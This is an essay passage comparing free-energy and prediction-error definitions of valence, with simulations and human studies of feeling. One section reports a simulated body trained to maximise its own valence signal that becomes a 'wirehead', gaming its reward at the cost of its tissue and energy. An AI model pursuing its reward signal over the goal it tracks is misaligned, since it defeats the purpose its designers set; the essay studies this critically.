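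A simple example shows how the first condition can hold without the second. Suppose the weather affects an animal's core temperature only through its skin. The outdoor temperature fluctuates around an average, the skin temperature moves towards the outdoor temperature, and the core temperature moves towards the skin temperature. All three change at the same rate and receive random disturbances of the same strength. If two such animals have equally warm skin but one has a warmer core, that animal's skin has probably cooled recently, which suggests colder weather. The core temperature therefore provides information about the weather that the skin temperature doesn't. For a given skin temperature, the correlation between core and outdoor temperature is about −0.04, whereas a Markov blanket requires it to be exactly 0.

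In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) found more broadly that the principle's assumptions fail for a very wide class of systems, those with weak, linear interactions, unless the agent and its environment affect each other symmetrically. In the example, the correlation would be exactly 0 if each influence were equally strong in both directions, but then the animal's skin would have to affect the weather as much as the weather affects its skin.

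In Bayesian networks, which model how variables depend on one another, the blanket is a tool for describing how some variables shield others from outside variation. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston and others treat this simple tool as a physical boundary and as the organism's means of sensing and acting. A blanket that is useful in a model of a cell need not correspond to any part of the cell.

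Supporters have accepted some of these points. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) agree that Aguilera and colleagues found an ambiguity in the equations for how a system's most likely state changes. But they think Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprise and free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum. They also say the critique improved researchers' understanding of what the principle covers. Friston and others responded to Biehl and colleagues in 2021.

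A correlation of −0.04 is small, so a Markov blanket may be a good enough approximation for many purposes. But Hohwy needs more than an approximation, because he presents the step from existence to minimising surprise as a conceptual truth. The argument from survival is less vulnerable to this objection because it can rely on physiology to show that mammals act to stay near 37 °C, whether or not everything that persists has to do something similar.

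### Animals that die in reproducing

Most Pacific salmon return from the sea only once, to spawn in the river where they hatched. They stop eating, use up their fat and much of their muscle on the way, and die soon after spawning. If survival is the standard, this journey is the most harmful thing a salmon does to itself.

Whether minimizing free energy means a salmon should migrate to its spawning ground depends on where the model's probabilities come from. In his 2013 argument, Friston interprets the probability of a state as the fraction of time the system spends in it. If a salmon lives for four years and spends its last two weeks on the spawning ground, the fraction is 14/1,461, or about 0.0096. Being on the spawning ground then has a surprise of 4.65 nats, compared with 0.01 nats for being anywhere else, so by this measure the salmon should stay at sea.

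If the probabilities come from the salmon's ancestors, the answer is the opposite, because every one of them reproduced. A mature salmon's model should then give spawning a probability close to 1, and failing to spawn would be very surprising. Di Paolo and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Clark about insects that change from larvae into adults, in which the whole life cycle is the organism's strategy for minimising free energy. But a model of this kind has to give the same state different probabilities at different ages, and Clark acknowledged that this conflicts with the assumption of a steady state.

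Judging a salmon's states by its ancestors' record also counts the wrong things as good. Its ancestors deteriorated after spawning as reliably as they spawned, so if a state is good for the salmon because its lineage makes it probable, the infections and organ failure of its last days are as good for it as spawning. A defender can reply that natural selection favoured spawning and that the deterioration merely came with it. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on which events help produce descendants, and the probabilities alone don't show that.

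The answer is simpler by Nave's standard. The journey upstream is bad for a salmon because the fish breaks down its own muscle to get there, and so is no longer fully rebuilding itself. This may well be right, just as starving is bad for an octopus guarding her eggs. But Solms would then have to give up the assumption that whatever an animal inherits a tendency to expect also keeps it alive. If salmon can feel, and their feelings follow their inherited expectations, swimming upstream might feel good to them even though it kills them.

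### From "bad for the agent" to "bad"

Suppose Nave is right about which systems have a standard of their own, and that a sustained rise in free energy is bad for all of them. Bacteria are among these systems, since they have to rebuild themselves continually. An antibiotic is bad for the bacteria that cause pneumonia, but almost nobody thinks it is wrong to take one.

As with the tapeworm and its host, a moral conclusion needs a further premise about whose good matters. Many philosophers think that only beings that can feel matter morally. If they are right, whether Solms has correctly explained feeling is important for ethics, and unfelt value matters only through its effects on beings that feel. Some environmental ethicists think that the good of every living thing matters, in which case the bacteria matter too, though perhaps very little. Both groups could agree on every measurement of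 free energy and still disagree about whose good matters.

Free energy can't be used to weigh one agent's good against another's. If a hawk caught a mouse, and the hawk's free energy fell by 3 nats while the mouse's rose by 3, the two changes would not cancel out, because each is relative to a different model. Leaving aside the log terms, an error of 2 adds 2 nats to a mouse's free energy if its model gives the signal a precision of 1, and 8 nats if the precision is 4, but the mouse with the higher precision isn't hurt four times as badly.

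Something that is bad for a person can still be the right thing for her to do. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger undergoes an operation her body doesn't need and loses a healthy organ. Under Solms's "biological ethic", this counts against her decision as far as her own survival is concerned. Whether she should have done it also depends on how much the stranger's life matters.

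## Simulated agents whose valence is computed from free energy

Researchers who connect feeling with free energy agree that valence reflects whether things are getting better or worse for an agent, but they have turned this idea into several formulas. Most have also programmed an agent that computes its valence from their formula while it performs a task. Because each program must assign a definite valence to every event, comparing these values shows where the formulas disagree, although it can't show whether real feelings follow any of them.

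### Valence as the rate of change of free energy

Joffily and Coricelli define valence as the rate at which free energy falls:

V = −dF/dt

The table gives their classification of emotions by the first and second derivatives of F.

| Emotion | First derivative of F | Second derivative of F | Course of free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | Negative | Negative | Falling faster and faster |
| Happiness | Negative | Positive | Falling more and more slowly |
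| Fear | Positive | Positive | Rising faster and faster |
| Unhappiness | Positive | Negative | Rising more and more slowly |
| Relief | Just below zero | Negative | Starting to fall after a rise |
| Disappointment | Just above zero | Positive | Starting to rise after a fall |
| Neutral surprise | Zero | Zero | Constant, whether high or low |

Psychologists and philosophers have usually explained these emotions by what someone wants and how sure she is that she has it. In Joffily and Coricelli's example, Lucia is waiting for a train that she wants to be on time. She hopes it is on time while she is unsure, and is happy once she is certain that it is. Joffily and Coricelli's own definitions leave out certainty and use only the shape of the free energy curve.

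They tested the definitions on an agent that watches a slot machine pay out either $1 or nothing and estimates the chance of a dollar. The chance is 0.5 for the first 100 plays. For the next 120 plays it switches between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 plays, and then the agent sees the first 100 outcomes again in the same order. Because the plays are separate events, the agent's valence is the free energy of the previous play minus that of the current one.

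The agent's model wrongly assumes that the chance of a dollar never changes, and valence compensates for this. Negative valence makes the agent less certain of its estimate, so the next outcome changes the estimate more. Positive valence has the opposite effect. A constant called mood also makes the agent more or less certain, regardless of recent events. *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original paper's effect the other way round, with happiness speeding up learning and negative valence slowing it down.

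With valence and mood switched off, the agent settled on an estimate of 0.5 and missed every change in the middle stage. With only mood switched on, at a slightly negative −0.13, it followed the changes about as well as a rival agent that explicitly estimates how changeable the machine is. When Joffily and Coricelli also switched on valence, the agent followed the changes more closely still, and its uncertainty returned to a steady level in the last 100 plays. The rival's estimates were less stable in those plays than in the first 100, although the outcomes were identical in both sets. The rival also needs three hidden states and three parameters, while the agent with valence needs two of each.

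Joffily and Coricelli then ran the task 100 times with new outcomes to test whether their definitions of hope and fear fit the traditional link with uncertainty. In the changeable stage, the variance of the agent's estimate averaged 1.07 after hope or fear and 0.69 after happiness or unhappiness. In the stable stages, the averages were 0.68 and 0.58. Hope and fear were thus associated with greater uncertainty, even though the definitions did not include this link.

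This is good evidence that the change in free energy is a useful signal for deciding how fast to learn. It is weaker evidence about pleasure, because nothing in the agent's model makes it prefer money. If the agent has seen a long run of zeros, a dollar is surprising and raises its free energy, so its valence is negative, whereas a gambler would be delighted. Joffily and Coricelli could give the agent a fixed expectation of winning, like the mammal's expectation of a 37 °C body temperature, but then they would have to decide which expectations to fix.

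### High but falling, low but rising

Suppose an agent's free energy is 5, then 4, 3, 1, 1 and 2. The table applies Joffily and Coricelli's definitions to each step. The last column is for an agent that expected its free energy to fall by 1.5 at every step.

| Step | Valence (fall in F) | Emotion | Fall in F minus expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | +1 | Positive, not yet classifiable | −0.5 |
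| 4 to 3 | +1 | Positive, neither hope nor happiness | −0.5 |
| 3 to 1 | +2 | Hope | +0.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | Turning point before disappointment | −1.5 |
| 1 to 2 | −1 | Fear | −2.5 |

The first stretch is worse if judged by its level of free energy, which averages 4, compared with 1.33 for the second. Its lowest value is also higher than the second's highest. But the second stretch is worse if judged by the rate of change, because valence adds up to +2 within the first stretch and −1 within the second.

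Joffily and Coricelli accept this. They cite a view that emotions depend on changes from what someone is used to, and give the example of a joke or a magic trick, which is most enjoyable when the puzzle resolves. The rate of change in free energy is therefore a plausible measure of feeling. It is a poor measure of harm, because an agent whose free energy has risen from 1 to 2 is still better off than one whose free energy has fallen from 5 to 4. A mammal whose body temperature stays at 41 °C has no increase in free energy from one minute to the next, but it is in great danger.

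In the argument from survival, "sustained rise" can mean either that free energy keeps rising or that it has risen and stays high. The definition of valence uses the first meaning, but physiology supports the second, because damage to an animal usually depends on how far it is outside its safe range and for how long.

Valence of this kind also can't measure how well a life has gone, because its total over time depends only on the first and last values of free energy. The total for the six numbers above is 5 − 2 = 3. An agent whose free energy started at 5, stayed at 50 for ten years and ended at 2 would have the same total.

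A further difficulty is pain that stays the same. If someone's toothache has been equally bad all week, the rate of change is zero and her valence should be neutral. Van de Cruys, in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (2017), and Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, in *The feeling of grip* (2019), offer a way round this. They relate feeling to how fast errors fall *compared with* how fast the agent expected them to fall. Neither work includes a simulation, but in terms of free energy the idea amounts to

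V = −dF/dt − r

where r is the expected rate of reduction. If the person with toothache expected her free energy to fall by 1 a day and it hasn't changed, her valence is −1. If she expected it to get worse by 1 a day, her valence is +1, which is a plausible account of relief that a bad situation has stopped deteriorating.

In the table, the agent that expected rapid progress has negative valence while its free energy falls from 5 to 3, because the fall is slower than it expected. The definition also implies, strangely, that once the person with the toothache stops expecting any improvement, r is zero and so is her valence. Resignation doesn't generally remove pain, although people do get used to some discomforts.

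### Confidence in a plan

In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) base valence on the agent's confidence in its own model of action. A drop in confidence has negative valence and an increase has positive valence. They call this change affective charge.

In the standard equations for an agent that chooses among separate plans, confidence changes according to

AC = Σ (p_before − p_after) × G

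Each plan has an expected free energy G. The agent gives the plan a probability p_before based on G alone, and a probability p_after once it has taken its observation into account. The sum, taken over all plans, is positive if the observation shifts probability towards plans with low G and negative if it shifts probability towards plans with high G.

Suppose an agent has two plans, with G equal to 1 and 3. At a confidence level of 1, it gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the average G is 1.24. If later events fit the better plan and raise its probability to 0.95, the average falls to 1.09 and the affective charge is about +0.14. If they fit the worse plan and the better plan's probability drops to 0.27, the average rises to 2.46 and the charge is −1.22.

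This solves the problem with the slot machine, where every unexpected outcome counted as unpleasant. A surprising observation can now have positive valence if it suggests that the agent's preferred plan is working. Pattisapu and colleagues describe a simulated agent, built by Hesp and colleagues, that became bolder in a T-shaped maze when its valence was positive. After Hesp and colleagues moved the reward, the agent's valence turned negative and it explored more cautiously. Valence is therefore useful for deciding how much to rely on a habit.

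The formula is less convincing as an account of suffering. If a rat is certain to receive a shock whatever it does, every plan has the same G, which was 4.605 in the earlier example. The plans' probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the observation, so the changes in them add up to zero, and still do when each is multiplied by 4.605. The rat's affective charge is therefore zero before, during and after the shock. A rat with no way out should be the clearest case of negative valence, but the formula makes its valence neutral. Hesp and colleagues could reply that they are describing how an agent evaluates its actions, but then an agent's situation can be bad in a way that this evaluation misses.

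### Changes in precision

For Solms, valence is the rate at which precision changes under the equation given earlier:

V = dω/dt = ½(1/ω − e²)

In *Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Timmer (2024) tested whether an agent could run on this definition. The simulated agent, a microscopic animal called Hydar, needs food and a suitable temperature. For each need, it has an internal sensor, a preferred value and an external sensor. Each part has its own precision, which follows Solms's equation. Timmer associates the precisions of the internal parts with feeling and those of the external sensors with attention.

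Hydar had two tasks, one for each kind of priority in Solms's theory. In one experiment, its preferences for food and temperature conflicted, so it had to rank one need above the other. In the other, Timmer added noise to each of the two external sensors in turn, so Hydar had to judge which opportunity it could still rely on. Its precisions closely matched the combined size of the prediction errors and the added noise. Timmer reports that Hydar managed both kinds of ranking, but calls the model a proof of concept in a heavily simplified environment.

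The experiments support Solms's claim that precision can rank needs. Whether a change in precision is pleasant or unpleasant is a separate question, on which Solms contradicts Joffily and Coricelli. For the cold animal from earlier, with an error of 2 and a precision of 1, Solms's formula gives ½(1 − 4) = −1.5, so the fall in its precision is unpleasant. The same fall lowers free energy, so for Joffily and Coricelli it is pleasant.

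The contradiction doesn't depend on these numbers. Solms derives his equation by assuming that precision changes in whichever direction lowers free energy. So as long as the error stays the same, every change in precision has positive valence by Joffily and Coricelli's definition, but every reduction in precision has negative valence by Solms's. Solms's answer fits this case better, because the animal is cold and failing to get warm. But once precision stops changing, both definitions give a valence of zero, even though the animal is still 2 °C too cold.

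### Better than expected

Pattisapu and colleagues argue that valence alone can't distinguish emotions such as anger and sadness, which are both negative. They add arousal, which ranges from calm to agitated. Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical one, and Pattisapu and colleagues compute a position on this circle from two formulas:

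Valence = ln p̃(o) − E[ln p̃(o)]

Arousal = −E_q[ln q(s)]

The first term in the valence formula is the utility of what the agent has just observed, and the second is the utility it expected. Here p̃ is the agent's distribution of preferences. Arousal is the entropy of the agent's beliefs, so an agent that is certain about the state of the world has zero arousal.

The simulated agent searches for an object, like someone looking for a lost wallet. It moves between connected locations, and when it reaches the object's location, it sees the object with a probability of 0.95. The five scenarios differ in what the agent believes at the start and whether the object is present.

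| Belief at the start | Object | Emotions in order |
|---|---|---|
| It could be anywhere | Present | Alert, calm |
| It is in one place (correct) | Present | Calm, calmer |
| It is in one place (wrong) | Present | Calm, angry, less and less alert, relaxed, calm |
| It may not be here at all | Absent | Alert, calm |
| It must be here somewhere | Absent | Alert, then alternating between anger and depression |

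The last two rows differ only in whether the agent's model allows for the object being missing. If it does, the agent treats each empty location as evidence that the object is missing and eventually gives up. Otherwise, the agent keeps searching and remains more agitated. Pattisapu and colleagues conclude that regulating emotion depends on a model that evidence can correct, which is a reasonable lesson from these two runs.

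As in everyday searches, the valence of an outcome depends heavily on what the agent expected. Suppose the agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to seeing the object and 0.1 to not seeing it. If the agent is sure it is in the right place, finding the object has a valence of only +0.11, while not finding it has a valence of −2.09. If the object is equally likely to be in any of ten places, finding it in the first has a valence of +1.99, and not finding it there has a valence of −0.21.

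But average valence over all the outcomes the agent expects is always zero, because the formula subtracts the average. If an agent's predictions are right, its valence will therefore average zero in the long run, however good or bad its life is. An animal that often goes hungry, and knows how often, will have the same average valence as one that always has enough to eat.

The rat that is certain of a shock is a problem here too. Its utility is −4.605, as it expected, so its valence at the moment of the shock is zero. Its arousal is also zero, because it has no doubt about what is happening. Neutral valence with low arousal counts as calm on Pattisapu and colleagues' circle. They acknowledge that they judged the emotions by whether they seemed plausible for the situation, and that they have not compared their results with data from people. The labels do seem plausible for a lost wallet, but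 the shock example shows that a plausible result in one task doesn't establish the general formula.

### Balduzzi's measure without a generative model

All the definitions so far start from an agent's beliefs, plans or errors. *Metacognitive Feelings* describes such theories as complementary to those that base emotion on interoception, the sensing and regulation of the inside of the body. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, combines the two approaches. He keeps the idea that valence is a rate, but measures how fast a body moves towards or away from death, and counts only changes caused by its internal signals. His definition needs neither a generative model nor free energy.

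Balduzzi starts from how responsive a system is. Its actions include everything from moving a limb to firing a neuron. A table called the Jacobian lists how much each action would change if each of the system's adjustable parameters changed slightly. The *scale* of the Jacobian is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and λ is the logarithm of the scale. If none of the system's actions respond any more, the scale is zero and λ is minus infinity. Balduzzi calls the states where this happens the terminal set, which for an animal is roughly death.

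Valence is then

v = Σ (∂λ/∂u) × (du/dt)

Here u stands for the system's internal inputs, such as the activity of pain receptors, hormones that signal how much energy is left, and forecasts based on these signals. The formula multiplies each input's rate of change by its effect on λ and sums the results. If damage or a drug makes the body less responsive without acting through an internal input, λ falls but valence doesn't change. Balduzzi uses this to explain why people don't experience going under an anaesthetic as terrible.

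Balduzzi restricts valence to self-sustaining systems, whose reserves run down unless they act to replenish them. This lets him explain where the standard comes from, which is difficult to do on the free energy account. A modeller doesn't have to choose a set point, because the terminal set follows from how the system works. But when Balduzzi explains why approaching that set is *bad*, he says that the system is failing in its effort to persist, so he still relies on the premise that survival is good for the agent.

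### Hunger and pain in a simulated body

Balduzzi tested the definition on a simulated body with an energy reserve, tissue that can be injured, and receptors that detect injury. He used ten randomly generated versions and presents the results as qualitative because the model is far from real biology. Some of the experiments only check consequences of the definition or of choices he made by hand.

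One of these checks concerns the fact that people enjoy food more when they are hungry. In the model, the reserve E multiplies all activity by E/(E + E₀), where E₀ is a constant. If E₀ is 1, a meal worth 1 unit raises λ by 0.59 when the reserve is 0.5, but only by 0.04 when it is 4. In the simulations, a meal's effect was also more than ten times larger when the reserve was nearly empty than when it was full. The same formula makes a loss change λ more than an equal gain does. Starting from a reserve of 1, gaining half a unit raises λ by 0.18, while losing half a unit lowers it by 0.41.

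Both Balduzzi's theory and the free energy account explain why people enjoy a meal more when they are hungry, so the result for food doesn't favour Balduzzi's. In the free energy account, with a precision of 1, a meal that reduces a hunger error from 4 to 3 lowers free energy by 3.5, while one that reduces it from 1 to 0 lowers it by 0.5.

They differ more over signals. When Balduzzi stopped the body from replenishing its reserve, its valence grew more negative as the reserve ran down. When he also blocked the signal for the reserve's level, the reserve fell as before but valence stayed at zero. In another run he left the reserve alone and set the signal to half its true value, and valence fell immediately. The body then became less active and gathered less food, which eventually caused an actual shortage.

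Forecasts can also act as internal inputs. Balduzzi trained a forecast to recognise a cue that came five steps before a loss of energy, and in all ten bodies valence became negative at the cue. If the loss didn't follow, valence turned positive when the cue ended, which resembles relief after a false alarm. In a related experiment, a forecast error of the same size had a much larger effect on valence when the reserve was low than when it was high, so Balduzzi's measure doesn't follow prediction error alone.

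This approach also gives a sensible result for the rat that is certain of a shock. The rat's valence turns negative at the tone, because it forecasts the shock, and again at the shock itself, because its pain receptors respond however well it predicted the shock.

For pain, Balduzzi simulated an injury to one of 32 locations on a body. In the intact body, valence was negative, and the effect was concentrated at the injured location. He then changed the simulation to imitate three clinical conditions. To imitate congenital insensitivity to pain, he left out the receptors. Valence was zero, and the body lost more tissue because it no longer withdrew properly. To imitate pain asymbolia, he kept the receptors working but stopped their signals from affecting activity elsewhere. The body still withdrew from the injury, but valence was zero. To imitate phantom limb pain, he activated the receptors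 without injuring the body. Valence was negative although no tissue was lost.

Balduzzi had set the body's response to injury by hand in those runs. In a later experiment, the body learned how much to reduce its activity when its receptors fired. It learned both to protect the injured part and to rest as a whole. When a repair took more energy, the body rested more and its valence became more negative. It lost less tissue than an untrained body.

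He also gave the body a hunger signal that could change how strongly it reacted to injury. In all ten versions, the body learned to rest less when it was hungry. The part of its negative valence that came from pain receptors shrank, but the total hardly changed, because the injury now caused more negative valence through hunger. The body also lost more tissue.

Rest is a problem for the definition. Someone tired after a long walk becomes less responsive as she dozes off in a chair, partly because of signals from her body. Balduzzi's formula therefore seems to imply that dozing off is unpleasant, but most people enjoy it. He could answer that sleep restores her reserves, so other signals push λ up at the same time. But the loss of responsiveness is large and immediate, while most of the benefit comes later.

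### An agent that maximises the measure itself

The body learned to rest when Balduzzi trained it on a version of λ that left out the effect of its pain receptors on activity, so it could improve its score only by preserving its energy and tissue. He then changed the goal to λ itself, with the receptors' effect included.

This body learned to become more active everywhere whenever it was injured. At first the injury gave it positive valence. The extra activity then used up its reserve and destroyed the injured tissue, and its total valence fell far below that of the other bodies. Balduzzi calls it a wirehead, an agent that stimulates its own reward signal instead of obtaining what the signal is supposed to track. He explains the result by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once someone starts optimising it.

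He also calculated the valence of the learning process. Learning to look after the body was unpleasant, because it made the body more sensitive to injury, while learning to become a wirehead was strongly pleasant. If the definition is right, an agent can harm itself while nearly everything it registers is positive.

Balduzzi can describe this clearly because he defines benefit separately from valence. A change benefits the body if it moves the body away from the terminal set by changing its energy or tissue, whether or not any signal registers the change. Solms and Friston use one quantity for both, holding that an expected rise in free energy is bad for the organism and that the organism feels this rise. The cold animal that lowers its precision is a mild version of the same problem, because it has positive valence by Joffily and Coricelli's definition without getting warmer.

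The experiment is therefore a reason not to give an agent the goal of maximising its own valence, even if the formula for valence is correct. It also suggests that a good formula for feeling needs to allow results that differ from a measure of harm, because feelings do not always match harm.

### Whether anything is good or bad for the program

These simulations show that the definitions of valence are coherent enough to implement, and that several of them improve control. Joffily and Coricelli's agent learns well in a changing environment with a simple model, Hydar can rank two needs, and Balduzzi's simulated body learns to protect itself.

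None of this requires feeling. Joffily and Coricelli's agent would make exactly the same estimates if someone renamed its valence "learning adjustment", or swapped the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" without changing the equations. We therefore can't tell from the program's behaviour which label is right, or whether either applies.

It also can't show that anything is bad for the program. When the wirehead's energy reserve runs out, a number in the computer's memory gets close to zero. The computer keeps running, and Balduzzi can restart the simulation with a full reserve. He agrees that the computer isn't self-sustaining, because its power comes from outside, and he applies his hypothesis to the body the simulation represents rather than to the simulation.

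For the same reason, he concludes that language models have no valence. A language model becomes unresponsive when its power is cut, but the model does nothing to maintain its power supply and receives no internal signal about it. He also doesn't think training feels good or bad to the model, because its trainers impose the error that training reduces.

Balduzzi does not count a robot that recharges its own battery as self-sustaining if it works at full strength until the battery suddenly cuts out. He would count it if its charge signal made it gradually less responsive as the battery ran down, and it had learned to recharge. It would then have valence if it also formed a single subject of experience, which he treats as a separate question.

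An engineer could turn one robot into the other by changing how its charge signal controls its motors. It would be surprising if that change determined whether anything could be bad for the robot. By Nave's standard, nothing can be bad for either robot, because recharging the battery doesn't rebuild the robot and a flat battery doesn't damage it.

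## Experiments on prediction error and feeling in people

People can report how they feel, whereas a number labelled "valence" in a simulation may not correspond to any feeling. Psychologists have therefore varied how far an outcome departs from what someone expected and asked how the person felt afterwards. Most of them measured reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Free energy uses a different kind of error, so these experiments support the free energy account less directly than they seem to.

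### Errors with and without a sign

Suppose a gambler expects £1. Her reward prediction error is +1 if she gets £2 and −1 if she gets nothing. Free energy squares the error, so with a precision of 1 both outcomes add 0.5 to it. Surprise has no sign either, because it depends on how improbable an outcome was, not on whether she wanted it. A sensory prediction error is an error of this kind about what someone sees, hears or senses in her body.

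*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* explains why the two kinds of error can go with different feelings. A positive reward prediction error means an unexpected reward, which is welcome, but in experiments on perception people tend to feel better when their predictions succeed. If the gambler is delighted with her £2, her delight supports a link between happiness and reward prediction error, but not one between unhappiness and rising free energy, because the £2 raised her free energy as much as getting nothing would have.

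The brain also seems to register whether an outcome was better or worse than predicted. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* examined an electrical brain response to feedback. As people learned which cues predicted a reward, the response moved from the feedback to the cues, but mainly for good outcomes. If the response tracked only the size of the error, it should have changed about as much for bad outcomes.

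### Happiness while gambling

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave people a series of choices about money and repeatedly asked how happy they were. In the main experiment, 26 people in a brain scanner chose 150 times between a certain sum and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to rate their happiness. Rutledge and colleagues modelled each rating as

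Happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

CR is a guaranteed sum the person took, EV is the average value of a gamble the person chose, and RPE is the reward prediction error when the gamble's outcome was revealed. The weights w set how much each term matters. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less. Its average value was 0.61, so a reward from five trials earlier had 8% of the effect of one just received.

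The model explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings on average. People started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise with their wealth. It went from 60 to 54 on a scale of 100, a change small enough to be due to chance. This fits the idea, shared by the free energy account and reward-based theories, that feeling reflects change rather than level.

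In a further experiment with 21 people, Rutledge and colleagues hid the results of about half the gambles to separate the effect of expectation before an outcome from its effect afterwards. Choosing a promising gamble made people happier even if they never saw the result. When they saw it, a higher payment made them happier, but a given payment pleased them less if they had expected more. A shorter version on smartphones produced over 200,000 ratings from 18,420 people. The researchers divided these people into 92 groups, and all three weights were positive in every group.

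Later work supports the model. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed the results in a preregistered study in 2021, according to FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* fitted a version of the model that allows for gradual drift in mood. This version explained 64 to 69% of the variation in one laboratory group and two online groups.

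Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, tested which part of the prediction error happiness follows. Their 75 participants repeatedly chose between two cars. The better car won 80% of the time in one task, and the chances changed during the other. The size of a prize was unrelated to the chance of winning it, so only the chance of winning was worth learning. Happiness followed the difference between whether people won and how likely they had thought a win was, but not the error that included the size of the prize.

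This is the most encouraging gambling result for the free energy account, because it connects happiness to what people are learning. But happiness still depends on the sign of the error, meaning whether the outcome is better or worse than expected. If a player thinks a car wins half the time, a win and a loss are equally surprising, yet only the win makes her happier.

### Exam grades and conversations

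Grades matter more to most students than a prize of a few pounds. Psychologists at the University of Miami and McGill University asked 249 undergraduates to predict their grade shortly after each midterm exam. After seeing the actual grade, the students answered a survey about their feelings every 45 minutes for about eight hours. The psychologists developed their model on data from 93 students and tested it on data from the other 156.

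In the second group, students who did better than they had predicted reported more positive feeling (estimate 3.10, standard error 0.43) and less negative feeling (−2.69, standard error 0.48). With this error included in the model, the grade itself had no clear effect on positive feeling but a small effect on negative feeling (−0.69, standard error 0.27), so a student who correctly predicted a low grade still felt somewhat worse than one who correctly predicted a high grade. The error's effect fell by half in 6 to 6.5 hours for positive feeling and in 8 to 8.5 hours for negative feeling.

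*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to chatbots. It explains changes in a person's happiness by the difference between how positive each of her messages was and how positive she expected it to be. This is weaker evidence about what causes happiness, because the tone of her own messages may just be another sign of her mood.

### How a pleasant surprise can fit the theory

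Defenders of the free energy account can explain in several ways why an unexpected win feels good. One is to give the gambler a fixed expectation of winning, as Joffily and Coricelli could have done for their slot machine agent. If her model always gives a win a probability of 0.9, a win has a surprise of 0.105 nats and a loss has a surprise of 2.303 nats, so a win after a loss lowers her free energy. But these values stay the same whatever the actual odds of winning, while Rutledge and colleagues found that a payment pleases people more when they expected less.

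Pattisapu and colleagues' definition of valence accounts for the odds because it subtracts the agent's expected utility from the utility it obtains. Suppose the gambler's preferences make the probability of each payment r proportional to e^r. The utility is the logarithm of this probability, which is r minus a constant, and the constant cancels in the subtraction. Valence is then r − E[r], the reward prediction error. The definition therefore fits the gambling results as well as a reward-based model does, so these results can't support it over such a model.

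Hesp and colleagues' definition, based on changes in confidence, also allows pleasant surprises. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) describes a change in confidence as a kind of reward prediction error and notes that earlier work had linked it to bursts of dopamine. Theories based on reward use the same evidence about dopamine, so it doesn't help decide between those theories and Hesp and colleagues' definition.

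Another possibility is that the pleasure comes just after the surprise, as the person makes sense of it and her prediction error falls. This follows from Van de Cruys's account and fits jokes and puzzles. It fits gambling less well, because a player can understand an unexpected loss as quickly as an unexpected win. To explain why the win feels better, the theory has to represent what the player wants.

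### What people compare an outcome with

An employee may be unhappy with a small raise because it is small, because she expected more, or because another job would have paid better. These explanations are hard to separate, since they all predict that a larger raise would please her more. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, separated them by comparing the pattern of effects each predicts. If only prediction error matters, for example, an extra dollar received should raise valence exactly as much as an extra dollar expected lowers it.

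Participants chose between two images and then saw what each image paid. The table shows how much of the overall pattern each explanation accounted for in two studies.

| Participants | What they rated | Reward itself | Prediction error | Comparison with the other image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | How they felt at the moment | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 191 | How the choice or outcome made them feel | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

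All three explanations contributed in both studies, but their importance differed greatly between them. The tasks also differed in other ways, including the size of the payments, but Parr and colleagues had expected the second question to draw attention to the reward itself. How an experimenter asks about feeling can therefore influence which theory does best.

The preprint *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* reports instead that only reward prediction errors mattered. Its analysis includes errors relative to a whole block of trials as well as to a single trial. This may explain part of the disagreement, because a loss someone expects can still be worse than their usual result.

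In a third study, with 421 people, Parr and colleagues changed expectations without changing what the images paid. Each trial began with an amount in a box, either a win or a loss of $2. Participants had a 50% chance of receiving this amount and a 50% chance of receiving what their chosen image paid, at most five cents. The image's payment felt worse when the box had contained a win, so feelings followed prediction error. These feelings also steered choices. Participants later tended to avoid images that had come with worse feelings, even though the box had nothing to do with the image and all the images had the same odds.

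### Surprising chords

Music is a better test of sensory prediction error because chords carry no monetary reward. *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019), a study led by Vincent Cheung, used a machine-learning model to calculate how surprising each of 80,000 chords from American pop songs was, and how uncertain a listener would be before hearing it.

Listeners rated chords highly when they had good reason to expect a particular chord and heard a very different one, or when they had little idea what was coming and heard one of the more likely chords. *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* describes the same pattern for melodies, which a separate group had found earlier. Cheung (2023) considers this an advance on studies of surprise alone because it can explain why some musical surprises are pleasant and others unpleasant. According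 to *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness*, both kinds of surprise also occur in complete pieces.

Two of the definitions of valence wrongly predict that a surprising chord in a predictable passage is unpleasant. Joffily and Coricelli's definition predicts this because the chord makes free energy jump. In Solms's definition, if we treat low uncertainty as high precision, a large error of 2 with a precision of 4 gives a valence of −1.875. His formula is right about a likely chord in an uncertain passage, where a small error of 0.5 with a precision of 0.25 gives +1.875.

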